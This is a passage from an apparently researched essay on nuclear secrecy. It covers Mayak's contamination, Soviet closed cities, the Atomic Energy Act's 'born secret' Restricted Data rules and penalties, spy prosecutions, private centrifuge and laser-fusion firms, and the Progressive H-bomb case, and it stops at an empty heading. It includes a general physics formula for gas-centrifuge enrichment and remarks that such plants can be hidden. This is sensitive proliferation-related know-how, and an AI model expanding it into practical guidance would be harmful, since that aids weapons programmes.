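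People living outside the fence had no such bargain. According to Brown, the 1957 explosion released 20 million curies of radioactivity, two million of which fell on farmland in a strip about four miles wide and thirty miles long. Farmers in 87 villages were harvesting. Soldiers in protective suits told them to bury their crops, and men, women and children did so with their bare hands. Officials evacuated three villages within ten days and had resettled four more by the end of 1958. They thought it too expensive to rebuild villages for everyone, so they bought up and destroyed the most contaminated produce. The Mayak plant had also been dumping waste in the Techa River, which other villages relied on.

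Brown argues in *Plutopia* that separating permanent staff from temporary workers, and nuclear zones from the land around them, allowed managers in both countries to play down accidents and pollute freely. The people with the best medical care and the most to lose by complaining lived inside the closed cities, while much of the harm fell on soldiers, prisoners and farmers. Some American evidence supports this. Los Alamos scientists carried out 254 tests in the 1950s and 1960s that released radioactive lanthanum into the air, and never told the Pueblo and other communities in the valleys below. According to Central New Mexico Community College, planners had written that the fallout would drift over "unpopulated areas".

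Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), an interview with Brown, states that Hanford and Mayak each released almost four times as much radiation as the Chernobyl disaster, over several decades. Such totals are a poor guide to harm because they add together substances that behave very differently in the body. Life expectancy in Ozersk was above the national average, but this does not show that Mayak was safe, because the authorities had selected workers partly for their good health and then gave them better food and doctors than other people had.

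Residents eventually learned that their water was contaminated and their children might be sick, but most still did not want to leave, according to The Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* (2016). The secrecy worked better against people living nearby than against the United States, since American intelligence heard about the 1957 disaster long before Medvedev's book was published.

### When the state could not pay

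Brown counts ten closed nuclear cities in the Soviet Union. One of them, Ozersk, did not appear on maps until 1989. Since 1992 Russian law has openly recognised closed cities as "closed administrative-territorial formations", or ZATO, a category that also includes naval and missile bases. The official list had 45 entries in 2009 and 38 in 2019, but Siddiqi attributes the changes to new administrative definitions rather than physical changes in the towns. He also cites a 2005 legal paper arguing that closed cities violate Russia's human rights obligations, including freedom of movement.

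Sarov and Ozersk were still closed in 2017, when Russians needed special permission to visit and the rules barred foreigners. Neither appears to have opened since. In the 1990s, although Sarov was closed, its scientists met often with scientists from Los Alamos to work together, and the two towns became sister cities.

The closed cities kept their fences after the Soviet Union ended in 1991 but lost most of their privileges. Budgets fell to a fraction of their former size, and living standards dropped quickly. The soldiers guarding the cities also had their pay slashed, and security became lax. The Soviet state had kept its weapons scientists in place by paying them well. Now thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear weapons could leave the country and had good reason to. Senator Sam Nunn warned that they might sell their services "to the highest Third World bidder". Under a law he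 sponsored with Senator Richard Lugar, the United States helped pay to dismantle Soviet weapons. The effort also led to a centre in Moscow, partly funded by the United States, that employed many former weapons scientists on civilian projects.

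## The Atomic Energy Act: Restricted Data and its criminal penalties

Under the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, an American weapons scientist could go to prison for passing on secrets, even after he had left the job. In the worst case, a court could sentence him to death. The Act also applied to people who had never worked for the government. Prosecutors have hardly ever used its secrecy provisions, so it is difficult to judge how much those provisions helped to keep people quiet.

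### From dissemination to control

The Army had expected Congress to pass a different law, what became the May-Johnson bill, which its lawyers drafted in the last weeks of the war with help from Vannevar Bush and James Conant. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress and eventually Truman rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power over nuclear technology, an argument that atomic scientists pressed hard. But its secrecy rules were fairly ordinary. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, explains that the new commission would have stamped its documents secret, as the Army and Navy did, and relied on the Espionage Act of 1917, the general law against passing on defence secrets.

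Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945. The historian Richard Hewlett traces how it changed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The first version listed "free dissemination of basic scientific information" among its purposes. A separate section, headed "Dissemination of Information", tried to divide science from technique. Scientists could publish theory and say what results were possible, while the commission could restrict the techniques for getting those results, but only within the terms of the Espionage Act. The bill was much stricter about materials and would have banned all private ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium.

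Within weeks, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada badly hurt the campaign against secrecy. Igor Gouzenko had exposed the ring, and the public learned of it in February 1946. According to Wellerstein, Groves leaked the story to the press, though he was not very worried about the ring because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important.

Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, also told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop even a government employee from passing on military information in conversation or in a private letter, unless prosecutors could prove subversive intent. The Act also did not cover information of military value that private people discovered for themselves.

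In April the committee rewrote the bill. It gave up trying to separate science from technique, made the common defence the "paramount objective" of the whole law, and renamed the section "Control of Information". It also created a legal category called Restricted Data. Conservatives in the House thought even this version was a plot to give the bomb to the Soviet Union, and some wanted to return the project to the Army for five more years. A motion to send the bill back to committee lost by only nine votes. Most of the conservatives' amendments failed, but they won the death penalty and compulsory FBI investigations. The scientists resisted little, since their movement had weakened and they mostly wanted a law that kept the military from taking charge. In Wellerstein's view, the scientists ended up with worse secrecy rules than those in the Army bill they had defeated.

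McMahon's committee did not expect the secrecy to work for long. It wrote in its report that the country's atomic secrets were largely "secrets of nature" that other nations "can and will discover".

### Restricted without a stamp

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on making fissile material or using it to produce power. Because the definition covers "all" such data, it includes a note about corrosion in a power reactor's core as well as a bomb blueprint. It applies regardless of how important the information is, who produced it or who owns it. The only exception is data that the AEC decides may be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

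Information on one of the three subjects is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if no official has seen it, and it stays restricted until the government releases it. Other defence information is unrestricted until an authorised official decides to classify it. Officials later called Restricted Data "born classified" or "born secret", although neither phrase is in the Act. Quist points out that, strictly speaking, the government has no power to make information Restricted Data and can only recognise that it fits the definition, then decide whether to release it.

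This odd arrangement was meant to limit the AEC. According to Wellerstein, the drafters wanted the commission to have the power to enforce secrecy but not to create it, so Congress defined the secrets itself. He calls the result "too-clever-by-half" and thinks it is probably unconstitutional. The arrangement was less strange in 1946 than it looks now, because the same Act gave the AEC a near monopoly on the plants and materials. Almost anyone who produced such information worked for the government or under contract to it, and the drafters were not thinking about anyone else.

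Their silence left it unclear whether the Act covered private work at all. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the AEC that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to include it. He suggested removing the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" to the definition. The AEC forwarded his letter to Congress, which did nothing. Private inventors and companies later forced the AEC to return to the question.

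The AEC released information slowly at first. When it took over in January 1947, it inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, nearly all of them restricted until somebody reviewed them. It appointed a classification officer at each main site and a committee of senior reviewers to keep the officers' decisions consistent. Releasing a whole subject was quicker, because new work on that subject was then unrestricted from the start. The AEC began with topics such as radiation instruments, particle accelerators and medical research. In August 1948 it released mathematics and most of physics and biology, but not fission, weapons or the properties of elements above atomic number 90. Scientists therefore still could not do open research on reactors, uranium (element 92) or plutonium (element 94).

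### What Congress changed in 1954

By 1953 American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but most of what they needed to know was secret. The AEC's director of classification told Congress that it was pointless to withhold reactor data that other countries had already published. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar association committee, wanted to reverse the rule so that atomic data would be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or the AEC had a definite reason to restrict it. A clause in a House bill would have declassified Restricted Data after three years unless the AEC specifically found that it should stay secret. Congress adopted neither proposal.

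The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the definition almost unchanged, but added the design of weapons to their manufacture and use. More importantly, it allowed the AEC to release data if publication posed no "undue risk" to the common defence. Under the old test, any harm at all was a reason to refuse, whereas officials could now decide that a small risk was worth taking. Quist credits this and other changes, including a duty to keep reviewing what was secret, with the eventual release of much information.

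The 1954 Act also let more people see what remained secret. Companies could see Restricted Data on civilian nuclear power if they accepted the AEC's security rules, and the AEC introduced the L clearance alongside the Q clearance. A new category, misleadingly named Formerly Restricted Data, covers information that is still secret but that soldiers can see with an ordinary military clearance. This information is mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are stored.

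Critics repeatedly attacked the born-secret rule. In 1956 a panel reporting to Congress recommended limiting it to weapons. The AEC objected that this would let the Pentagon decide which of its own reactor technology to keep secret, a power Congress had given to a civilian agency. The definition of Restricted Data still covers the same three subjects.

### The penalties

The punishments depend mostly on the offender's state of mind. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to anyone who has the information, "lawfully or unlawfully", so it covers a thief or a journalist as well as an employee. The Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* has a much milder penalty for insiders who merely disclose the information.

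| Offence (current section) | Who can commit it | Maximum in 1946 | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on data, intending to injure the United States (2274(a)) | Anyone | Death | Life in prison |
| Passing on data, intending to give a foreign nation an advantage (2274(a)) | Anyone | 20 years | Life in prison |
| Passing on data with reason to believe that it will be used for either purpose (2274(b)) | Anyone | 10 years | 10 years |
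| Acquiring data, or tampering with documents or equipment, with either intent (2275, 2276) | Anyone | Death or 20 years, depending on intent | Life in prison |
| Knowingly telling an unauthorised person (2277) | Present and former staff of the government, its contractors and its licensees | No specific offence | $12,500 fine |

In 1946 the death penalty also required a jury recommendation, and no prosecution could begin without an express order from the Attorney General. Congress abolished the death penalty for these offences in 1969. It added the offence of knowing disclosure in 1954, with a fine of $2,500 that it raised in 1999. The Act has never provided a prison sentence for knowing disclosure.

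Suppose that the exact gap between two parts of a warhead is still secret, and that three people each give it away.

The first is a spy who gives the figure to a foreign government to help that government. She could go to prison for life under section 2274(a), and the foreign agent who sought the figure from her could receive the same sentence under section 2275.

The second has never worked for the government. He calculates the gap from published physics and puts it on a website. The calculation is not a crime, but publishing the figure could bring him ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine under section 2274(b) if he had reason to believe that a foreign weapons programme would use it. Otherwise, none of the offences in the table applies, because section 2277 covers only insiders and people who conspire with them.

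Even the ten-year penalty is doubtful in his case. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, conceded that the wording could cover private work, but doubted that Congress would have intended such a drastic step without mentioning it. The government has tried only once to enforce the rule in court against an unwilling publisher, and that case, in 1979, ended before an appeals court could decide it. Since 1998 the Department of Energy has been able to treat private work as Restricted Data only after the Secretary or deputy secretary personally decides to do so in writing.

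The third is a cleared engineer who mentions the gap to a friend over dinner. If he knew, or had reason to believe, that the figure was restricted and his friend was not authorised to hear it, section 2277 allows a fine of up to $12,500. If he also had reason to believe his friend would pass it to a foreign government, he could get ten years under section 2274(b). Prosecutors could also use the Espionage Act, which allows up to ten years for wilfully giving defence information to someone not entitled to receive it.

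Under the Atomic Energy Act, an outsider who never agreed to secrecy can face ten years in prison, while an employee who breaks a signed secrecy agreement may face only a fine. The penalty depends on what each had reason to expect from the disclosure, but the difference also suggests that Congress relied on something other than prison to discipline employees.

### The few prosecutions

Prosecutors charged Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, the most famous atomic spies to stand trial in the United States, with conspiracy under the Espionage Act rather than the Atomic Energy Act. David Greenglass had supplied his information from Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945, before the Atomic Energy Act existed, and the Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after they acted. The Espionage Act allowed the death penalty for spying in wartime, and after the jury convicted the couple in 1951, the judge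 sentenced them to death.

In June 1953, lawyers argued that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 governed the Rosenbergs' sentence because the charge described a conspiracy lasting until 1950. Under that Act, a judge could impose death only if the jury recommended it, which this jury had not done. Justice William Douglas halted the executions so that the courts could consider the argument. Two days later the full Supreme Court overruled him, because the atomic spying had taken place before the Act and Congress had written that the Act's secrecy section "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". The Rosenbergs were executed that evening.

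The trial also showed that prosecuting people for giving away secrets can require the government to release secrets itself. According to Wellerstein, officials had originally put implosion among the facts they would never release, but by 1951 they had declassified it so that prosecutors could use it as evidence against the Rosenbergs.

Few prosecutions under the Act's own secrecy provisions are known, and the most prominent ended without a conviction under the Act. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapons-design files onto portable tapes. Most of the 59 counts were under the Atomic Energy Act and required proof that he intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. The government then dropped every count except one under the Espionage Act, and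 the judge apologised for how he had been held.

The convictions all came from FBI undercover operations. Roy Oakley, who worked for a contractor at the old gaseous diffusion site in Oak Ridge, tried to sell pieces of enrichment equipment to an undercover agent he thought represented France. He was sentenced to six years in prison in 2009.

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni worked as a physicist at Los Alamos until 1988. Twenty years later he offered to help Venezuela develop nuclear weapons, and gave a long document on how to do so to an FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Venezuela was not involved. He admitted passing on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would give Venezuela an advantage, an offence that carries up to ten years in prison, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five. His wife Marjorie, who had also worked at the laboratory, received a year and a day.

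Jonathan Toebbe was a Navy engineer with a security clearance who worked on submarine reactors. In 2020 he mailed a sample of restricted documents to a foreign government and offered to sell more. The FBI obtained the package, and an agent posing as the buyer paid him in cryptocurrency. Toebbe left memory cards at agreed places while his wife Diana kept watch. In 2022 a judge rejected the couple's first plea agreements as too lenient, then sentenced him to more than 19 years and her to almost 22. Only section 2274(a) allowed sentences that long, since the lesser offence carries at most ten years. The law applied to reactor documents because the definition of Restricted Data covers the use of nuclear material to produce energy as well as weapons.

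### Fear of prison or fear of losing the job

A Department of Energy lawyer has come close to saying that the Atomic Energy Act works mainly as a threat. At a 1980 hearing, Congressman Paul McCloskey asked the lawyer, Eric Fygi, whether threatening to use the Act was more important than the Act itself. Fygi replied, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases." McCloskey suspected that the government was leaving the threat in place because it would lose if a court tested the law. Fygi denied that this was a deliberate policy.

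The threat of prosecution can be enough to enforce secrecy. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. Quist records that the magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. The AEC was not the magazine's employer and could not take away its clearance, so the magazine's staff complied out of fear of the law, a sense of duty, or both.

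The AEC had more convenient tools for controlling its own workforce. The 1946 Act required contractors to agree in writing not to give anyone access to Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated that person and the AEC had approved the access. The AEC also wrote its other security rules into the contracts. The House Committee on Government Operations found that these contract terms kept all the Restricted Data of the 1950s under the commission's control, which let it avoid the question of private work. This was possible because the government owned the plants and paid for nearly all the research.

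Officials could also act against an employee far more easily than a prosecutor could. Strauss suspended Oppenheimer's clearance without proving intent to a jury or revealing a secret in open court. For the engineer who talked at dinner, losing his clearance and then his career would be a far heavier penalty than the $12,500 fine.

Prosecutions may have been rare because the penalties frightened people, because the clearance system kept out those who would have talked, or because the FBI missed those who did, as it missed Theodore Hall during the war. The small number of prosecutions therefore does not show whether the penalties deterred people. The convictions are slightly more informative, since a possible life sentence did not deter Toebbe and a clearance investigation had not screened him out. But these are the cases in which both methods failed, and they do not show how many other people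 either method stopped.

Administrative control probably mattered more than criminal law for people who still had jobs to lose. It was faster, needed less proof and affected every cleared employee every day. Criminal law mattered more for outsiders and former employees. By the time Mascheroni approached the supposed Venezuelan, he had been out of the laboratory for twenty years and had no job or clearance left to lose.

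## Private employers: plant contractors, centrifuge firms and laser fusion

The young women who watched needles at Y-12 worked for Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera company Kodak, rather than for the government. Union Carbide, a chemical company, ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, DuPont built and ran Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. Most of the people who kept American nuclear secrets during the war therefore had a private employer. From 1960 a few companies began nuclear research with their own money, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found them much harder to control.

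### Who employed whom

At a contractor-operated plant, the government owns the land, buildings, machines and products. A company or university hires the staff, pays their wages and can dismiss them. The government repays those costs and usually adds a fee. DuPont took a fee of one dollar because it did not want to look like a war profiteer.

The government put its security rules into the contract, and the contractor made obeying them a condition of the job. An employer could therefore act against someone who broke a rule before any prosecutor did. Hugh DeWitt was a physicist at Livermore in California, the country's second nuclear weapons laboratory, which the University of California also ran. In December 1979 the laboratory began investigating whether he had broken its employee conduct policies, partly by putting classified information into an affidavit for a court case. It did not need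 the Justice Department's permission to do this. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the laboratory's security manager said it also had to report possible crimes to the Department of Energy, which would tell the FBI. The Department of Energy had reportedly declassified the information by then, which some people thought would make a prosecution harder. The Justice Department decided in September 1980 not to prosecute.

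Even people who knew the system well could mistake contractors' employees for government employees. Congressman Paul McCloskey, who had spent months on the subject, listed DeWitt among six "government employees" whose writings the Department had classified. All six worked at laboratories that universities ran under contract.

### What the government owned instead

The government could enforce secrecy without employing the workers itself because it owned the plants and, by law, the fissile material. It also paid for nearly all the research and bought everything the plants produced. A contractor that fell out with the AEC could not sell enriched uranium to anyone else.

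Everyone on the project, "both scientific and industrial", also had to assign their inventions to their government, as Henry Stimson announced on the day of the Hiroshima bombing. A patent normally rewards an inventor for publishing, so officials needed a way to apply for patents on the bomb without revealing its secrets. Between November 1944 and December 1946, they filed 25 applications with the Patent Office but kept the papers themselves, in sealed packages. In 1950 AEC officials took the packages to the Patent Office, watched staff inspect and reseal them, and took them away again. After a review in 1979, the Department of Energy kept the contents secret but abandoned the applications, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 does not allow patents on inventions useful only in nuclear weapons.

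The 1954 Act also covers inventors who have never worked for the government. Anyone who invents something useful for producing fissile material or atomic energy has to apply for a patent or report the invention. If the inventor applies for a patent, the Patent Office shows the application to the government, which can ask for a secrecy order forbidding the inventor to disclose it. If the inventor reports the invention, officials can decide that it is Restricted Data. The House Committee on Government Operations doubted that inventors had a real choice between the two. In 1980 the Department of Energy was maintaining secrecy orders on 76 privately owned applications, and such orders lasted 11 years on average.

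Inventors had little prospect of being compensated for secrecy restrictions on their work. The law on secrecy orders let them seek compensation for damage the orders caused, but the Atomic Energy Act had no equivalent for inventions that officials classified as Restricted Data. The Act did set up a board to hear claims for awards and royalties. By 1980 the board had considered 40 applications, two of which included claims over secrecy orders. It rejected one and settled the other for $120,000.

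### Permits to hold secrets

From 1951 the AEC let some companies interested in nuclear power join study groups, and by December 1954 there were eighteen. In April 1955 it replaced the groups with a general system of access permits. According to Quist, a permit gave its holder access to Restricted Data on civilian uses of atomic energy for the holder's "business, trade or profession".

In return, the company had to follow the AEC's security and classification rules, and its staff needed Q or L clearances. Permits did not cover nuclear weapons, gaseous diffusion or naval reactors. The Department of Energy still had rules for such permits in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022).

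A permit essentially gave a company data in exchange for AEC control over how the company used it and over anything secret the company discovered in the process. This worked as long as every company wanted the data, since a company that could manage without it had no obvious reason to apply.

### The centrifuge firms

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, in a fast rotor. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, crowd towards the wall, so the gas near the axis has a higher ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 than the gas at the wall. In a simple rotor at equilibrium, it is higher by a factor of

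exp(Δ*M* *v*²/2*RT*),

where Δ*M* is the difference in mass between the two kinds of molecule (0.003 kilograms per mole), *v* is the speed of the wall, *T* is the temperature and *R* is the gas constant. At 400 metres a second and room temperature, the factor is about 1.10. The best possible porous barrier of the kind used at Oak Ridge gives 1.004. A centrifuge plant therefore needs far fewer stages than a gaseous diffusion plant, and a country could build one small enough to hide.

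When several American companies asked in 1960 to work on centrifuges, the AEC could not easily refuse. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the research that made the method attractive, and the United States wanted its own companies to compete with them. AEC staff proposed permits that would require each company to hand over all the technical data it produced and let the government use its inventions in return for royalties.

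The staff soon saw that a company that did not want the AEC's data could avoid the terms. Several companies had also objected to giving up their own data. The AEC replied in April 1961 by declaring that the terms applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired", which closed the loophole, at least on paper.

By 1964 the AEC's contractors were so far ahead that its staff wanted to end private access to its centrifuge data. They drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would have required a permit to pass on Restricted Data a company had produced privately. They had also considered forbidding private people to share or receive centrifuge information, but rejected this because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without due process and compensation. Franklin Parks, the AEC lawyer working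 on the draft, thought the government would owe nothing.

Wayne Barrett, the Justice Department lawyer who doubted that the Act covered private work, pointed out that it required contractors and licensees to promise secrecy in writing. He took this to imply that the AEC could not control information held by anyone else. Parks conceded that this argument had "substantial merit" but replied that Congress in 1946 had been determined to protect the bomb, and that each clause should be read in that light. The New York City Bar Association later called the AEC's argument "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights, and thought the regulation unconstitutional. The nuclear industry's trade association worried that companies would have to give the AEC a great deal of commercial information, which in their experience it did not always keep from their competitors.

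The commissioners put Part 26 aside in January 1969, after five years of drafting, and never issued it. Meanwhile, in the mid-to-late 1960s, the AEC asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge work, and all four complied, according to Quist. Neither Quist nor Richard Hewlett, in his history for the House committee, mentions any compensation.

The AEC had never established that it could order private centrifuge research to end, but these companies had good reasons not to test its authority. They held AEC permits, and because the AEC owned every enrichment plant in the country, they probably could not have found a buyer for their centrifuges if it objected.

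### KMS and the laser

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as in a hydrogen bomb. In laser fusion, a pulse of laser light compresses and heats a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until some of the nuclei fuse. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, returned from a Soviet conference in 1968 wanting to study it. He did his first calculations under a government contract, then took the results to KMS Industries, a Michigan company founded by Keeve Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur. Siegel hoped to build a fusion reactor and get rich from it.

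The main dispute became what Brueckner knew and how he knew it. He had advised Los Alamos in 1953 and knew that a hydrogen bomb uses X-rays to compress its fuel. He apparently did not know that John Nuckolls had been working secretly on laser fusion at Livermore since 1960. Wellerstein asked him about this repeatedly in an oral history, *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008). Brueckner said that he and his colleagues had set up their computer model to study heating and were surprised to find the pellet imploding. He denied a Los Alamos physicist's accusation that he had stolen the idea, but accepted that his knowledge of the bomb had influenced his early designs in some way. As Wellerstein says of knowledge in Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), "It walks around with people." Probably nobody, including Brueckner, could have separated what he worked out himself from what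 he had learned through weapons work.

Some laser fusion research was open and some was secret. The AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-23*, issued in April 1969, left heating a uniform target with a focused beam unclassified, but treated pressure from accelerating or stopping solid or liquid matter differently. If Brueckner's memory is right, his model began as open research and entered the secret area when the pellet imploded.

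When Brueckner told the government in October 1969 what he was doing, officials ordered him and Siegel to stop at once. According to Scienceline, they threatened Brueckner with jail for allegedly possessing nuclear weapons technology. If they meant possession alone, the threat was doubtful, since Department of Energy witnesses told Congress in 1980 that the law does not forbid merely having Restricted Data. Siegel took the dispute to AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg, who let the work continue as a classified project. Brueckner remembered the AEC as strict but fair and said the delay lasted a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression, and they are better evidence than a recollection almost forty years later.

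With Part 26 abandoned, the AEC needed another legal basis for controlling laser fusion companies. It returned to the no-cost contract, which it had used in the 1950s. Under such a contract, a company accepted the government's secrecy rules but received no government money. The AEC's general counsel had criticised this approach in 1967, writing that "control by a process of negotiation seems an inappropriate method of governing". The advantage of these contracts was that a company that had signed one could hardly argue that the rules did not apply to it.

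The government's rules also covered hiring at KMS Fusion, the private company Siegel formed in 1971 to do the work, even though the government did not pay its employees' wages. Brueckner's papers suggest that the company's roughly 40 scientists all had to be American citizens who had never worked on military lasers, although he did not remember either condition.

The AEC also controlled what KMS could say. Siegel had complained to newspapers that the government was silencing him. In May 1972 the AEC allowed Nuckolls to describe laser fusion at a public conference, and in September he published an outline of the method in *Nature*. Brueckner had no warning of the paper and was upset to read things in it that he had not been free to publish. KMS lost much of its lead because anyone could now enter the field.

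Scienceline presents the disclosure as the government's answer to Siegel. But the AEC's *Final Report of the Laser Classification Panel* (1971) had proposed gradual declassification a year earlier, so the AEC may have been planning the disclosure anyway. Either way, KMS was in a bad position, because the AEC decided what was secret in the field and the AEC's own laboratories were the company's main competitors.

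Brueckner also waited more than eleven years for a patent on fuel pellets. He applied in July 1970, and the government put the application under a secrecy order that October and lifted the order four years later. The Patent Office then refused the application on the grounds that the pellets were useful only in an atomic weapon. A federal court overturned the refusal in June 1980, with the Department of Energy supporting Brueckner, and he received the patent in October 1981. He never made money from it because the rights belonged to KMS.

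The expense of a large enough laser, rather than secrecy, ruined the business. On 1 May 1974 KMS produced neutrons from laser fusion, which GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser Fusion Program* (1978) accepts as the first in the United States. But Brueckner's early calculations had underestimated the laser energy required by a factor of about a thousand, and no private investor was likely to pay for a laser that large. Brueckner left in 1974. Siegel asked the government for money and had a fatal stroke in March 1975 while testifying to Congress for the request.

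No source on the case mentions compensation to KMS for the stop order or its lost lead. KMS had set out to beat the national laboratories, but it eventually became a paid government contractor. GAO reports that the company held research contracts in 1976 and 1977, met their terms, and made several unique contributions to the manufacture of fuel pellets. Parts of the laser fusion work stayed secret until the Department of Energy decided in December 1993 to release them, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

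### An Australian secret

In the SILEX case, the US government classified technology from an Australian company, Silex Systems. In 1992 the company began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers. The laser's wavelength excites molecules containing uranium-235 but has little effect on the others, so the two kinds can be separated. In 1996 USEC, the company that ran the American enrichment plants, bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process. The US government owned USEC until it was privatized in 1998.

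In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice in the Federal Register (2001) is only a few sentences long. It cites the Atomic Energy Act and a rule requiring the Secretary to tell the public whenever he uses this power, but contains no details of what he classified and no offer of compensation.

Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called the decision a highly unusual infringement of free speech. Ordinary defence secrets come under a presidential order that applies only to information in which the government has some stake, for example because it owns or paid for it. Information can be Restricted Data even if the government has no stake in it. The newsletter described the decision as the first of its kind in over twenty years and later called the case unique. It then published a correction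 after the Department's head of classification recalled at least one other case, involving a different laser enrichment method. His predecessor also named the KMS case. Secrecy News also cites a 1972 public notice that told "any person" working on isotope separation to inform the AEC as soon as a method had worked. The few known cases may therefore understate how often officials approached private researchers.

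Silex had little reason to resist secrecy, which was one condition of entering the American market, and the company kept ownership of its technology. An American declaration alone could not have bound a company in Australia, but the two governments had signed an agreement in May 2000 to allow the technology's use in the United States. Silex says that both governments classified the technology in June 2001.

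The business has been slow to develop. USEC later dropped the project, and Global Laser Enrichment, formed in 2007 to commercialise the process, completed a test facility in North Carolina in 2010. In 2012 it won the first American licence for a full-scale laser enrichment plant, but then shelved the plant. In 2016 it agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Department of Energy as raw material for a possible plant in Kentucky. That plant would depend on the government for both its licence and its uranium.

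### Ownership, bargains and law alone

The government controlled its contractors mainly through ownership. Because it owned the plant and paid for the work, it could write secrecy into a contract without anyone having to settle whether Congress could restrict a private person's ideas. It owned the patents on contract work for the same reason. The government could do all this without employing the staff itself, so the Manhattan Project's large private workforce is not much evidence that secrecy can be enforced without the state.

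Access permits gave the AEC control over companies through a narrower kind of ownership, because it had information they wanted. The permits stopped working as a general method of control once a company could do its own research. The AEC then tried to rely on law alone, but went five years without agreeing on a regulation.

The private companies complied anyway, but each wanted something from the government. The centrifuge firms wanted to keep their permits, KMS needed approval and later money, and Silex needed access to the American market. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how a company that wanted nothing from the government would have behaved.

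The law still mattered in these bargains. Secrecy orders could bind inventors who had no government contract. A company with its own money, scientists and ideas would have been unlikely to sign a no-cost contract unless it thought refusing was dangerous. The AEC could use that fear only while nobody tested the law in court, and a company that hoped to do business with the AEC was unlikely to test it.

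## The Progressive case and knowledge outside the cleared workforce

The centrifuge firms and KMS gave way to the AEC without a court fight, partly because each hoped to do business with it. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had no such hopes and was willing to go to court. In early 1979 it prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Such a bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a second stage in which light nuclei fuse, and how the explosion does this was still secret. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work, asked a court to stop the article.

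### Encyclopedias, factory tours and a hint

Morland wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and thought a model of a bomb would make his lectures more vivid. He writes that he also came to want a test case against the Atomic Energy Act (Morland 2005). He read encyclopedias and interviewed scientists. With a $500 travel allowance from the magazine, he took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made or assembled the bomb's components. For years, George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had challenged his graduate students to work out the secret, but none had.

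Morland relied on conversations as well as library research. In November 1978 he showed an encyclopedia drawing to a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos and asked him to add some detail. The man remarked on what was missing, and Morland suddenly saw how the pieces might fit. He has always insisted that nobody gave him classified documents, though according to Kirkus Reviews he seems to have misled a few interviewees about his purposes. His article therefore combined deduction with other people's unguarded remarks, and it is hard to say how far he would have got by deduction alone.

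On 27 February the magazine sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused and said they would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order blocking publication.

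### What each side argued

The government relied on two sections of the Act. One forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will help a foreign nation, and the other lets courts stop violations in advance. The government did not claim that Morland had stolen anything. As the press lawyer James Goodale pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979), under the government's theory the information only had to fit the Act's definition of Restricted Data. The government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked it. It argued in a footnote to its brief that even Morland's original work would be secret, because Congress had wanted such information "classified at birth".

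Government lawyers conceded that some of the article was already public, but argued that putting scattered facts together was dangerous and that the article contained a core that nobody had published. Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb the AEC had cut in 1950, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described.

The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same information, and that other countries either had it or could get it. It cited a wartime espionage case against a man who had used magazines, catalogues and conversations to compile reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany. An appeals court had ruled that passing on openly available material was not espionage. The magazine also argued that the Act was too broad, since it restricted everything on a subject regardless of where it came from, and too vague, since a citizen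 could not tell what officials had released.

Some experts supported the magazine on the facts. In an affidavit reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they noted that the basic idea took up only eleven lines of the manuscript and said they thought many competent scientists could work it out from public sources.

### A shortcut for a medium-sized nation

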